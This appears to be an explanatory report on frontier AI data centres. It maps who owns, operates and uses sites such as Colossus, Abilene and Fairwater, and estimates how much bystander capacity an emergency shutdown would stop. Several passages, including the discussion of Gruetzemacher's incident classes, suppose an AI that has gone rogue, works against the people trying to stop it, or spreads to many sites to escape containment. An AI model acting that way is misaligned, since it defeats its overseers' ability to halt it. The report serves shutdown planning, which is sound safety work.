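# Dedicated AI Campuses and Shared Cloud Regions: What Else Stops When Frontier AI Is Shut Down

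## What AI campuses and cloud regions are, and why sharing matters in a shutdown

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These frontier developers run their models in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers with their own high-capacity power supply and cooling. Some data centres are used almost entirely for AI. Others belong to the big commercial clouds, where the computers next to the AI may be running a bank's app, a shop's checkout or a tax office's website.

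Where a model runs matters most when someone has to shut it down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities may need to close a data centre quickly because an AI inside it has gone rogue, or because an attacker is using it for a large cyberattack. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model ran in only one place. If that were a campus that housed nothing else, the developer's customers would lose their chatbot and few other people would notice. If it were a shared cloud region, and the authorities could only switch off the whole region, any bank, shop or tax office that ran its systems there would lose them too. Such harm to people and services that the shutdown did not target is called collateral damage.

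Real cases are messier, partly because a developer can run the same model at many sites at once, so closing one site stops only a fraction of it. A shutdown's reach is the share of a model's or developer's total running capacity that it stops. A shutdown can easily have a small reach and still disrupt many other users.

### Training, inference and the places where they happen

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes it as a cycle, repeated trillions of times, in which the model takes in text or images cut into small units called tokens, predicts the next token, checks the prediction against the right answer and adjusts itself. Inference is running the finished model on someone's request, for instance when an office worker asks a chatbot to shorten an email.

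Halting a training run delays the developer, and the public may never hear of it. When inference halts, customers immediately see error messages. The industry is not putting training and inference in separate buildings, so an official cannot simply close the training sites and leave the rest alone. Training was once one long job, but Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists several: pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Some of this work consists largely of running a model, as inference does, and learning from its output. Microsoft also wants to be able to switch its newest AI sites between training and serving customers as demand shifts, according to *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, so a site that only trains models now may be serving customers a few months later.

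A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a cloud company serves many unrelated customers. A bank's app and a clinic's booking page may depend on the same region without either business knowing of the other. Microsoft counts more than 400 data centres in 70 regions, or roughly six to a region. In *Global infrastructure*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a region as a physical location with several availability zones.

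An availability zone is one or more data centres that should keep running when another zone fails. AWS's *Availability Zones* explains that each zone has its own power and network connections, and that zones share no generators or cooling equipment. They are up to about 100 km apart, far enough that one flood or fire should not hit two of them, but close enough for a customer to keep two copies of its data synchronised to within a few milliseconds. AWS also staggers its software updates so that a faulty one does not reach every zone at once. A shop that runs its checkout in two zones should therefore stay open when a fire closes one. These measures protect against accidents, which tend to affect one place. An order to switch off a whole region would stop every zone in it, including both of the zones running the shop's checkout.

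The shop in this example is a tenant, a customer whose work runs on computers or in buildings that someone else owns. A data centre with one such customer is single-tenant, and one with several is multi-tenant. The distinction matters legally in some places. A 2023 note on a tax bill before the Texas Legislature separates single-tenant "enterprise" data centres from multi-tenant "colocation" ones, because the state's tax exemptions had until then favoured the single-tenant kind.

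A dedicated AI campus is a site of one or more buildings whose computers work almost entirely on AI. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for example, has three very large buildings on 315 acres. An ordinary cloud data centre runs many small, independent jobs such as websites, email and business applications. Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs describes these as "millions of separate applications for multiple customers". At Fairwater, hundreds of thousands of AI chips can instead work on a single job. Each chip processes a slice of the training data and must share its results with all the others before training can continue, so one slow part leaves the rest idle. The site also has a separate, conventional-looking data centre of storage and ordinary processors, but it too is there to support the AI chips.

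Microsoft has linked the Wisconsin site by dedicated fibre to a second Fairwater site in Atlanta so that both can train one model together. Shutting down either site could therefore stall work at the other, several states away. The disruption would still be limited to AI work and would not affect services such as shop checkouts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, covers 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the electrical capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead). It defines an AI data centre as a set of buildings near each other, usually within 10 km, that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run chips specialised for AI. The definition does not require a site to have only one user or to run only AI, so a site's inclusion does not show that it is dedicated,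 and its other users need to be checked separately.

### Who owns, operates and uses a site

Companies often call their AI sites "dedicated," but the term leaves unclear who they are dedicated to. One party may own the land and building, another may own the chips, a third may operate the site, and a fourth may use the computing power. Shutting down a site may therefore involve contacting several parties.

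At the data centre in Denton, north Texas, the landowner, the leaseholder, the chip owner and probably the user are all different organisations. The city owns the land and leases 78 acres of it to Core Scientific, a company that used to mine bitcoin there. KERA News' *Goodbye, crypto; hello, AI* (2024) reported that the city council approved changes to the company's power contract and lease in November 2024, as it turned the whole data centre over to high-performance computing for AI. Core Scientific then converted the mining buildings. The chips inside belong to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* estimates that they have the computing capacity of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, on 262 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the "likely" user.

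The operator is harder to identify. Texas keeps a public register of data centres that qualify for tax relief, the Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas*. The Comptroller's *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions* gives the official definitions: the owner is whoever owns the building, and the operator is whoever controls access. The register lists Core Scientific and CoreWeave as joint operators at Denton and a CoreWeave company as the occupant. The entry gives no building owner and does not mention OpenAI.

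For Barber Lake, another Texas site, the same register lists a company belonging to the former bitcoin miner Cipher as the owner, the cloud company Fluidstack as the operator, and the AI developer Anthropic as the occupant. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, the main entries name Oracle and the landowner's side but leave out OpenAI, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists as the user. So "occupant" sometimes means the company whose models are running and sometimes a company that rents computers to it. The "owner" field in Epoch AI's database can also mislead. The Epoch AI documentation explains that it means the owner of the chips, who need not own or operate the building, and that a separate field covers users.

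The arrangement at Denton is common. Most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A developer whose model has gone wrong therefore often cannot cut the power itself, and whoever can may not know what is running. The developer can withdraw its model, the chip owner can stop renting out the machines, and the operator can close the building. Each step stops a different amount of other people's work, so a shutdown order has to name the right party as well as the right place.

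### Dedicated to AI, but not to one developer

A site may serve several users even if all its chips run AI. Microsoft's Fairwater sites support OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team and its Copilot assistant, along with what the company calls other leading AI workloads. If a court ordered a Fairwater site to close because of an OpenAI model, Copilot would lose some of its capacity too. That loss is an example of bystander capacity, which is capacity that a shutdown stops even though it was serving someone other than the target.

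The boundaries of a campus can also be unclear. Next to the Abilene campus, the developer Crusoe (2026) is building a second one for Microsoft, with two buildings and its own 900-megawatt power plant. Crusoe describes the two campuses as one site of about 2.1 gigawatts, so an order to close "the Abilene site" would be ambiguous once the new buildings open in 2027. Closing only OpenAI's buildings would leave Microsoft's work running, provided that the two campuses share nothing essential.

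A data centre's users can also change. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to hand the whole capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic within a month, while its own AI arm, xAI, carried on at a second site. Colossus 1 remained just as dedicated to AI, but an emergency plan that still listed xAI's models there would have cut off Anthropic's customers.

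A site with a single developer may run more than one model. Developers keep several versions in service while training the next ones, often on interchangeable chips. Closing such a site to stop one dangerous model would also stop the harmless ones there. "Dedicated" can mean dedicated to AI, to one developer or to one model, and a shutdown disrupts less unrelated work at a site that is dedicated in a narrower sense. Most sites in the news are dedicated only to AI or to one developer.

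### Why the size of the damage affects the decision

Collateral damage may make a necessary shutdown less likely. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that officials will more readily authorise an emergency shutdown if they know that its harm will be manageable. He is writing about loss of control, by which he means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An official who expects a shutdown to paralyse hospitals and payments will hesitate, perhaps for too long.

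He applies the argument only to what he calls adversarial incidents, in which an AI is working against the people trying to stop it and someone has to decide how far to go. For accidental incidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading in a market crash. These trip at a preset threshold, so they don't depend on an official who may be reluctant to act. He reasons from incentives and cites no cases of officials who held back. The argument still seems right, because few officials would black out a region's payment systems on an uncertain warning.

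Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers local measures, up to the closure of a single facility. In Class 1, authorities seriously restrict critical infrastructure by shutting down particular computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cutting networks or disabling robots. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of power and production on a wide scale. He expects that this would harm billions of people through lost food, water and medical care, and reserves it for cases where the alternative is the disempowerment of humanity. The threshold for using each class should be roughly proportional to the damage that class would do.

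Under that rule, the level of danger that justifies shutting down a model depends partly on the kind of data centre it runs in. Closing one AI campus falls within Class 0, while closing a cloud region is a Class 1 measure. An official could therefore stop the same model at a lower threshold of danger, and so presumably earlier, if it ran on the campus instead of in the region. This follows from Gruetzemacher's scheme, though he does not draw the conclusion himself. The priorities he names for making shutdowns bearable are food, medicines and backup power.

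In the same paper, however, Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that an incident would ever call for closing just two or three data centres. If closing one is not enough, the AI has probably spread or is already running in many places, and the response has to be much larger. A dedicated campus helps little once the model is no longer confined to it. A shutdown that does less harm is also easier to order on a false alarm.

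### Losses that separation cannot touch

A shutdown of frontier AI hurts two groups of people, who need different remedies. The first group is tenants who share the infrastructure but don't use the AI, such as a shop whose checkout runs in the same cloud region as the model. They lose their service only because of where it is hosted. The second group is people who use the AI, such as a programmer whose coding assistant stops in the middle of a task or a call centre that answers its customers through a chatbot.

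Moving the model to its own campus protects the shop but not the call centre, which loses its chatbot wherever the model runs. A single business can belong to both groups. If its website runs in the cloud region and the model handles its customer service, separation would keep the website running but leave the phones unanswered. Other AI developers on a shared campus are also tenants, as are their customers indirectly. Protecting them would require separating AI developers from one another, not just from banks.

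The value of separation therefore depends on how large the tenants' losses are compared with those of the AI's own users, which depends on who uses each site now. Public information about this is incomplete. Epoch AI could name a user, with varying confidence, for 71 of the 96 sites in one version of its database.

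## Finding out who uses the largest AI campuses

No public register lists the users of every large AI site, and even the Texas register leaves some out. Private trackers fill part of the gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis charges for its data, which covers about 5,000 facilities according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). Epoch AI publishes its estimates site by site, so most of the figures below come from Epoch AI.

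Epoch AI's database is large but far from complete. In September 2026, when it covered 86 sites, *AI data centers* put their share of the world's AI computing capacity at 44%. By early December the database had grown to 99 sites, but the share had barely changed, presumably because others were also building. *Methodology* puts it at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI has searched most thoroughly in the United States. Its database leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and can easily miss sites of less than 100 megawatts, which may together have a lot of capacity. One would expect AI to share buildings with other work more often at these older and smaller sites, so a count without them probably overstates how separate AI is from ordinary computing.

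### Estimating capacity from the air

AI computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors, so satellite photographs show rows of large fans around the buildings or on their roofs. Epoch AI's analysts look for these fans, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the builder normally needs an air-quality permit. The application often gives the number of generators and their power, and sometimes includes a site plan.

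From the type of cooling unit, its size and the number of its fans, Epoch AI works out how much heat one unit can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling also has to remove. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same figure, which confirms the cooling capacity but not the power of the computers. Epoch AI now puts the IT power of each of the three Omaha buildings at only 79 megawatts, so estimating computer power from cooling capacity leaves more room for error than estimating cooling capacity from fans.

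When a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI can start from them instead, which it considers more trustworthy:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The extra 14% covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI also uses the chips to estimate how much computing a site can do. It expresses this in H100-equivalents (H100e), which are the site's maximum speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100 chip. When SpaceXAI added 30,000 Nvidia B200 chips to Colossus 1 in July 2025, the estimate for the site rose from 200,000 to 276,000 H100e, so each B200 counted as about 2.5 H100s.

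Most companies do not disclose their chips. For those sites, Epoch AI assumes that a new building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier, and calculates the computing capacity from the building's power. An error in the power figure therefore leads directly to an error in the H100e figure.

Cross-checks catch some mistakes. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six separate indications of power per building, including cooling. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an early calculation gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove much more heat.

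Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 megawatts, the true value would usually be between about 700 and 1,400. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a giant campus from a medium-sized one, but too rough to show which of two giant campuses is larger.

### Why users are harder to identify

Satellite images can be used to count a data centre's fans, but they don't show who is renting the chips, so Epoch AI relies on announcements, company filings and press reports to identify users. It acknowledges that it sometimes does not know who uses a data centre, or how much of it each user has, because the contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. It therefore labels users "likely" or "speculative" when it is less confident about them.

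Epoch AI uses "compute" to mean the capacity of a site's AI chips alone, so even an entry that is certain leaves out the other computers there. A campus could have a hall of ordinary servers running payroll software for hundreds of firms without changing the H100e figure.

Another tracker, Cleanview, maps American data centres but does not label campuses as AI or non-AI because, it says, most new ones can serve both AI and cloud computing. That is reasonable for a national map, but contracts and filings usually provide enough evidence to label the largest campuses.

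### SpaceX's Colossus sites

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux building in Memphis. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, filled it with chips in 2024 and 2025 for its own Grok models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the site's IT power at 340 megawatts and lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips but Anthropic as their only user.

SpaceX may have handed Colossus 1 over to Anthropic in May 2026 partly because the site worked poorly with its other data centres. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect them. Colossus 1 contains three types of Nvidia chip.

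According to SpaceXAI's announcement of the deal, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 to increase capacity for subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, its paid plans for individuals. If Colossus 1 is still used this way, closing it would slow or interrupt a service while people are using it, and would barely affect Grok.

Colossus 2, a newer and much larger site in the same city, is harder to classify. It is now the biggest AI data centre in the database by both power and computing capacity, which Epoch AI puts at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e. The August version of Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor as users of the site but does not assign them to buildings.

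SpaceX's share sale prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), confirms the first two. It states that SpaceXAI was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, and it describes agreements that give Anthropic computing capacity at both Colossus sites. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

Neither company has published Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, but it can be estimated. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's deal covers roughly 325,000 chips across the two sites. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000, which leaves about 100,000 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI concluded from SpaceX's filing and its own observations that Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 chips by mid-June, so Anthropic would have had a little under a quarter of them. The site has grown by about a third since then, so Anthropic's share will have fallen unless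 it has rented more.

On those numbers, an order to close Colossus 2 because of an incident during Grok 5's training would also have stopped around 100,000 chips that were working for one of SpaceXAI's main competitors. Those chips are all bystander capacity, even though the whole site is used for AI.

Google may also be there. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply it with about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. The Next Web reported that Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. Fortune describes both contracts as renting out spare capacity at the Colossus complex. However, the passage of SpaceX's filing reposted in the forum post *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million* (SmokingJoe, 2026) does not name a site, and Epoch AI's August entry does not include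 Google among the users of Colossus 2.

Google's fee works out at about $8,400 per chip per month, against roughly $3,800 for Anthropic, most of whose chips are in the older Colossus 1. The higher price would be consistent with Google using the newer chips at Colossus 2, but it could also reflect a shortage by the time Google signed, so placing Google at Colossus 2 is still a guess.

Google evidently received its chips somewhere. It could have cancelled the contract if SpaceX had failed to deliver by 30 September, with a month's grace, according to *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). The contract was still running on 28 November, when Kowalski reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said Google wanted more (*Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026).

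The boundaries of Colossus 2 are changing too. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported in November that Musk had announced two additions, Gun Range and Spam, in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, expect Gun Range to take about four months to build. Once it opens, a Tennessee court would presumably have no power over part of the site, and closing all of it would require action by both states or the federal government.

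SpaceX has good reason to take on more tenants. Renting computing power to Anthropic and Google already brings in more than half its revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues expect SpaceX to become the world's largest AI cloud. They report that it plans to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027, more than half of the total capacity Epoch AI currently tracks, and they think it will rent out at least one planned Texas site to other companies. If they are right, a list of two or three users per site will soon be incomplete.

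### Campuses that serve one developer

OpenAI is the only known user of the Stargate campus in Abilene. Crusoe is the developer, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings have been running since about 1 November 2026, with 824 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to just over a million Nvidia H100 chips.

The evidence is firmer for six of the buildings than for the other two. On 10 September an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings to its customer, totaling 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI inferred that they would be ready by early November by comparing how they looked in March with how an earlier building looked at the same stage.

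The campus that Crusoe is building next door for Microsoft began as a possible expansion of OpenAI's own campus. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere and Microsoft took over the project. A planned building can therefore pass from one company to another before any chips are installed.

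The 900 megawatts usually quoted for the new campus is the capacity of its power plant. Crusoe gives the IT power as 336 megawatts for each of the two buildings, or 672 in all. Measured by IT power, Microsoft would have about 45% of the computing capacity on the combined site and OpenAI 55%. An order to close everything in Abilene because of an OpenAI model would therefore shut down almost as much Microsoft capacity as OpenAI capacity.

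The arrangement is simpler at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic is the only user, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The campus has 18 buildings with an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI expects 14 more buildings to bring the total to 1,925 megawatts in early 2028. It uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest chips, so New Carlisle has only about four-fifths of Abilene's computing capacity despite having more power.

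The usual method works poorly here because the buildings have no large cooling units outside. Epoch AI instead tracks construction, using the rule of thumb that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. In October 2025 the head of AWS said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI then believed were operating.

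New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a larger system that Amazon built for Anthropic. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported less than two weeks later that Rainier extended over three states and that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips. About half of Rainier was therefore outside Indiana at the time. As far as public sources show, closing New Carlisle would spare AWS's ordinary customers, but it would not have stopped Rainier then.

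Meta owns and uses the chips at its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, but other companies own some of the buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mixture of weatherproof tents, conventional data centres and colocation buildings along the whole length of a business park. The data centre company QTS owns one of the buildings already in use, and Epoch AI expects three from another company, Vantage, to open during 2027. An official who wanted to close Prometheus would have to deal with these landlords, even though Meta is the only user.

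Epoch AI's latest total for Prometheus, 676 megawatts, is partly a forecast. The last figure based on observation is 471 megawatts, from 31 August, when infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of a group of six tents. The power plant beside them was running at 69% of its capacity, close to the two-thirds one would expect with four of six tents in use. Epoch AI added the other 205 megawatts on 30 November because planning documents suggested that more of the site's power supply would be ready by then.

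Epoch AI's entry for Prometheus lists Meta as the user but does not break down how Meta uses the chips. Meta trains AI models, but it also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which use AI to choose what people see. If some of the chips are used to rank posts and advertisements, closing Prometheus would affect those services too. No outside company appears to depend on the site, but that does not mean it runs only frontier models.

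### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Like Colossus 2, Microsoft's Fairwater sites have several AI users, and nobody has published how much of the capacity each one uses. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates 636 megawatts of IT power in four buildings at Fayetteville, outside Atlanta. QTS built the site and Microsoft is its tenant. Microsoft owns the chips, but Epoch AI marks both OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users.

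That seems more cautious than the evidence requires. Microsoft has said that its Fairwater sites support OpenAI and its own AI teams, and SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI as one of the Atlanta site's biggest customers. Herrera (2025), reporting for the Wall Street Journal when the site opened, also named the French developer Mistral AI and Musk's xAI. That would make four frontier or near-frontier developers on one campus, two of which Epoch AI does not list.

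Herrera was describing plans in November 2025, but six months later xAI's parent company had so much spare capacity that it was renting out Colossus 1. It is unclear whether xAI ever moved any work to Atlanta or still has some there, so an official would have to ask Microsoft.

Two more buildings are under construction on the same campus, and Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. If QTS leases them to another company, "Fairwater Atlanta" and "the QTS campus at Fayetteville" will no longer refer to the same buildings. An order to QTS could then close more buildings than an order to Microsoft.

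The Wisconsin site is smaller for now. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one working building of 369 megawatts, in use since April 2026, and again marks OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users. Epoch AI expects a second building in early 2027 and nine more by mid-2028, which would bring the site to 2,263 megawatts, nearly twice the current size of Colossus 2. O'Brien mentions that OpenAI is also building a site in Wisconsin with Oracle, so "OpenAI's Wisconsin data centre" could soon refer to either of two sites whose chips have different owners.

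Even an accurate breakdown of users might be short-lived, because a cloud company has every reason to fill idle machines with someone else's work.

### Google's clusters in Ohio and Nebraska

Ordinary cloud customers may be using Google's sites. Google develops frontier AI, designs chips and runs a cloud business, so using its own sites requires no contract that outsiders could read. Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* estimates 303 megawatts of IT power at one site in Ohio, and Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* estimates 333 megawatts at another. Both list Google as the owner of the chips. They also list Google DeepMind, which develops the company's Gemini models, as the user, but label this "speculative".

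Epoch AI's Nebraska entries are no more certain. *Google Omaha* and *Google Papillion* each estimate 237 megawatts and list Google DeepMind as a speculative user. *Google Lincoln*, which covers a 141-megawatt site further west, lists no user. The five sites total 1,251 megawatts, about the same as Colossus 2, and the public record does not establish who uses any of that capacity.

SemiAnalysis provides the best available evidence that Google mixes AI with other work. According to a summary by Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis found that Google's clusters around Columbus and Omaha, each made up of several campuses, run both AI and cloud workloads. At the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus sites had more than a gigawatt of total capacity, including about 500 megawatts for AI.

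Epoch AI's figures broadly agree on the AI part. Early in 2026, its estimates for Columbus and New Albany totalled 549 megawatts. The comparison is loose because the two organisations may not be counting the same buildings. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* counts four Google campuses across three counties in central Ohio, while Epoch AI has separate entries for only two Google sites there.

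If SemiAnalysis is right, half of the Columbus cluster's power was going to work other than AI, and switching off the entire cluster to stop a Gemini model would have stopped that work too. It might have included running websites and databases for firms that had never bought an AI product. Among the large sites, Columbus is the clearest example of the harm that a dedicated campus avoids.

However, an average for the cluster does not show what is inside each building. Google might keep its AI chips in newer buildings and its ordinary servers in older ones, in which case an official could close the AI buildings and leave the rest running. It might also put both in the same halls, in which case a shutdown could affect all of the cluster's capacity rather than half. Neither estimate shows which arrangement Google uses.

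Epoch AI's coverage rules may also leave out some buildings that do ordinary cloud work. Its Papillion entry starts with the first building of a 2020 expansion, so it excludes any earlier buildings on the campus, where ordinary cloud work would be most likely. Papillion also has only half as much AI computing capacity as Omaha for the same power. This is not clear evidence of non-AI servers, because Epoch AI lists older Google chips at Papillion, which do less computing per watt and could explain the whole gap.

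Meta has a site across the road from Google's in New Albany. Two sites a few metres apart can therefore belong in different classes, and an order that cut off the whole business park would stop both.

### Sorting the sites, and keeping the list current

The table puts each site in one of three classes. "One AI user" means the evidence points to a single company, and "several AI users" means two or more companies share a site used for AI. "AI mixed with general cloud" means ordinary cloud work probably shares the campus or cluster. The power figures are Epoch AI's latest, and for Google they cover only the buildings in Epoch's database.

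| Site | IT power | Chip owner | Users | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic | One AI user |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI | One AI user |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta | One AI user |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 MW | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | One AI user |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee, with additions in Mississippi | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor; possibly Google | Several AI users |
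| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft; possibly Mistral AI and xAI | Several AI users |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Several AI users |
| Google Columbus and New Albany, Ohio | 636 MW | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative), cloud customers | AI mixed with general cloud |
| Google Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln, Nebraska | 615 MW | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative), cloud customers | AI mixed with general cloud (Lincoln uncertain) |

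The sites in the table together have about 6.4 gigawatts of IT power, two-fifths of the total in Epoch AI's database. Sites with one AI user account for 2.9 gigawatts, those with several for 2.3, and Google's mixed clusters for 1.25. An official who closed the wrong one of these large sites would therefore more often disrupt another AI developer than a bank. These proportions probably do not hold for the smaller and older data centres missing from the database.

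The SpaceX contracts show how quickly such a table can go out of date. If either SpaceX or Anthropic gave notice on 1 January 2027, their agreements could end on 1 April. Colossus 1 might then go back to running Grok, pass to a new tenant or be split among several. In the first two cases it would still belong in the class "one AI user", but the table would name the wrong user. If Anthropic left Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would have more of the site to itself, and a shutdown would stop less bystander capacity.

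Google's contract has a similar clause, which takes effect after 31 December 2026. Ninety days is short compared with the time researchers take to update their records. Epoch AI's list of users for Colossus 2 was dated 12 August, so by mid-November it was more than 90 days old. A campus's users can also change in less than 90 days. A tenant can stop using chips while still paying for them, and Anthropic moved into Colossus 1 within about a month of the announcement.

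Capacity figures go out of date just as fast. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had added 300 megawatts and moved into first place. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. Epoch AI expects the next sites to break it to include Goodnight, a Google DeepMind project due in October 2027, and QTS Cedar Rapids, due a month later. It names no user for Goodnight, and neither an owner nor a user for QTS Cedar Rapids.

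An official planning for a shutdown would do better to ask the chip owners who their current tenants are than to rely on any published list. Between them, six companies own all the chips at the sites in the table, and each must at least know whom it is billing.

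## Finding where customers' requests are answered

A chip owner's billing records show who rents a site, but not whose requests its chips are answering. This matters little for training, because a training run stays at one site or a few linked ones. Inference can be spread across many sites, because a developer loads complete copies of the finished model onto many separate groups of chips, and each copy can answer a request without the others. Software sends each request to a copy with spare capacity, so two consecutive questions from an office in Lyon may go to Sweden and Virginia.

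### From an office to a chip

Suppose an insurer in Zurich uses Claude to summarise claims. It reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that sells access to many developers' models. When an employee presses "summarise", the insurer's app fetches the claim from a database, adds an instruction and sends both to Bedrock's web address for the Zurich region. So far, only ordinary servers have handled the request.

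Bedrock checks the app's login and permissions and reads the name of an inference profile, a routing rule for one model. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* distinguishes the source region, where a request enters, from the destination regions, where Bedrock may send it. Bedrock automatically chooses a destination region, where a group of AI chips holding a copy of the model generates the summary token by token. Bedrock then returns the summary to the app.

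In a worked example, AWS looks up the European profile for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Zurich. Its six destinations are Stockholm, Paris, Milan, Spain, Ireland and Frankfurt. Zurich is not one of them, so every summary would come from another country. If the authorities closed the Zurich region, the insurer's app would stop, even though the closure would not affect any chip running the model. If they closed Frankfurt instead, the insurer might notice nothing if the other five regions had enough spare capacity.

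The insurer could also send its request directly to Anthropic's own gateway, the servers that check a customer's key and pass the request to a copy of the model. By default, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the model may run in any available geography. A customer can pay 10% more to restrict it to the United States. The reply includes only the geography where the model ran, such as "us", which could mean any of dozens of buildings.

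### Frontier models in ordinary cloud regions

Bedrock has three kinds of routing. In-region routing keeps a request in one region, geographic routing keeps it within an area such as the United States, and global routing can send it almost anywhere. The availability of in-region routing for a model is the best public evidence that a region has chips running that model, because requests cannot leave the region.

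By that test, several frontier models run in the same regions as ordinary business software. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists in-region service in Northern Virginia, Ireland, Stockholm and Melbourne. Channy (2026) announced on the AWS blog that Claude Fable 5 was available in Northern Virginia and Stockholm from its launch in June 2026. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock at about the same time, a month after the company revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft. They became available in Northern Virginia on 11 June, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models now available* (2026).

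OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached Bedrock in September, is harder to locate. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists in-region service only in Oregon, but customers can call the model through global routing from 17 regions, including São Paulo and Mumbai. A customer in São Paulo can therefore use Astra even if no chip in Brazil runs it.

AWS is also vague about where it can send a global request. It describes the destinations in one place as all its commercial regions, and in *Global cross-Region inference* as the "supported" ones. The list can grow as AWS opens regions, and Bedrock may use a region that the customer has never enabled. Customers can find out afterwards which region processed a request, because AWS's logs record it, according to a daily.dev summary of an AWS article.

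A million tokens of input to Astra cost $10 with global routing and $11 with either alternative. Customers with no legal reason to keep their data in one place therefore have a financial reason to choose global routing, which makes their requests hardest to locate.

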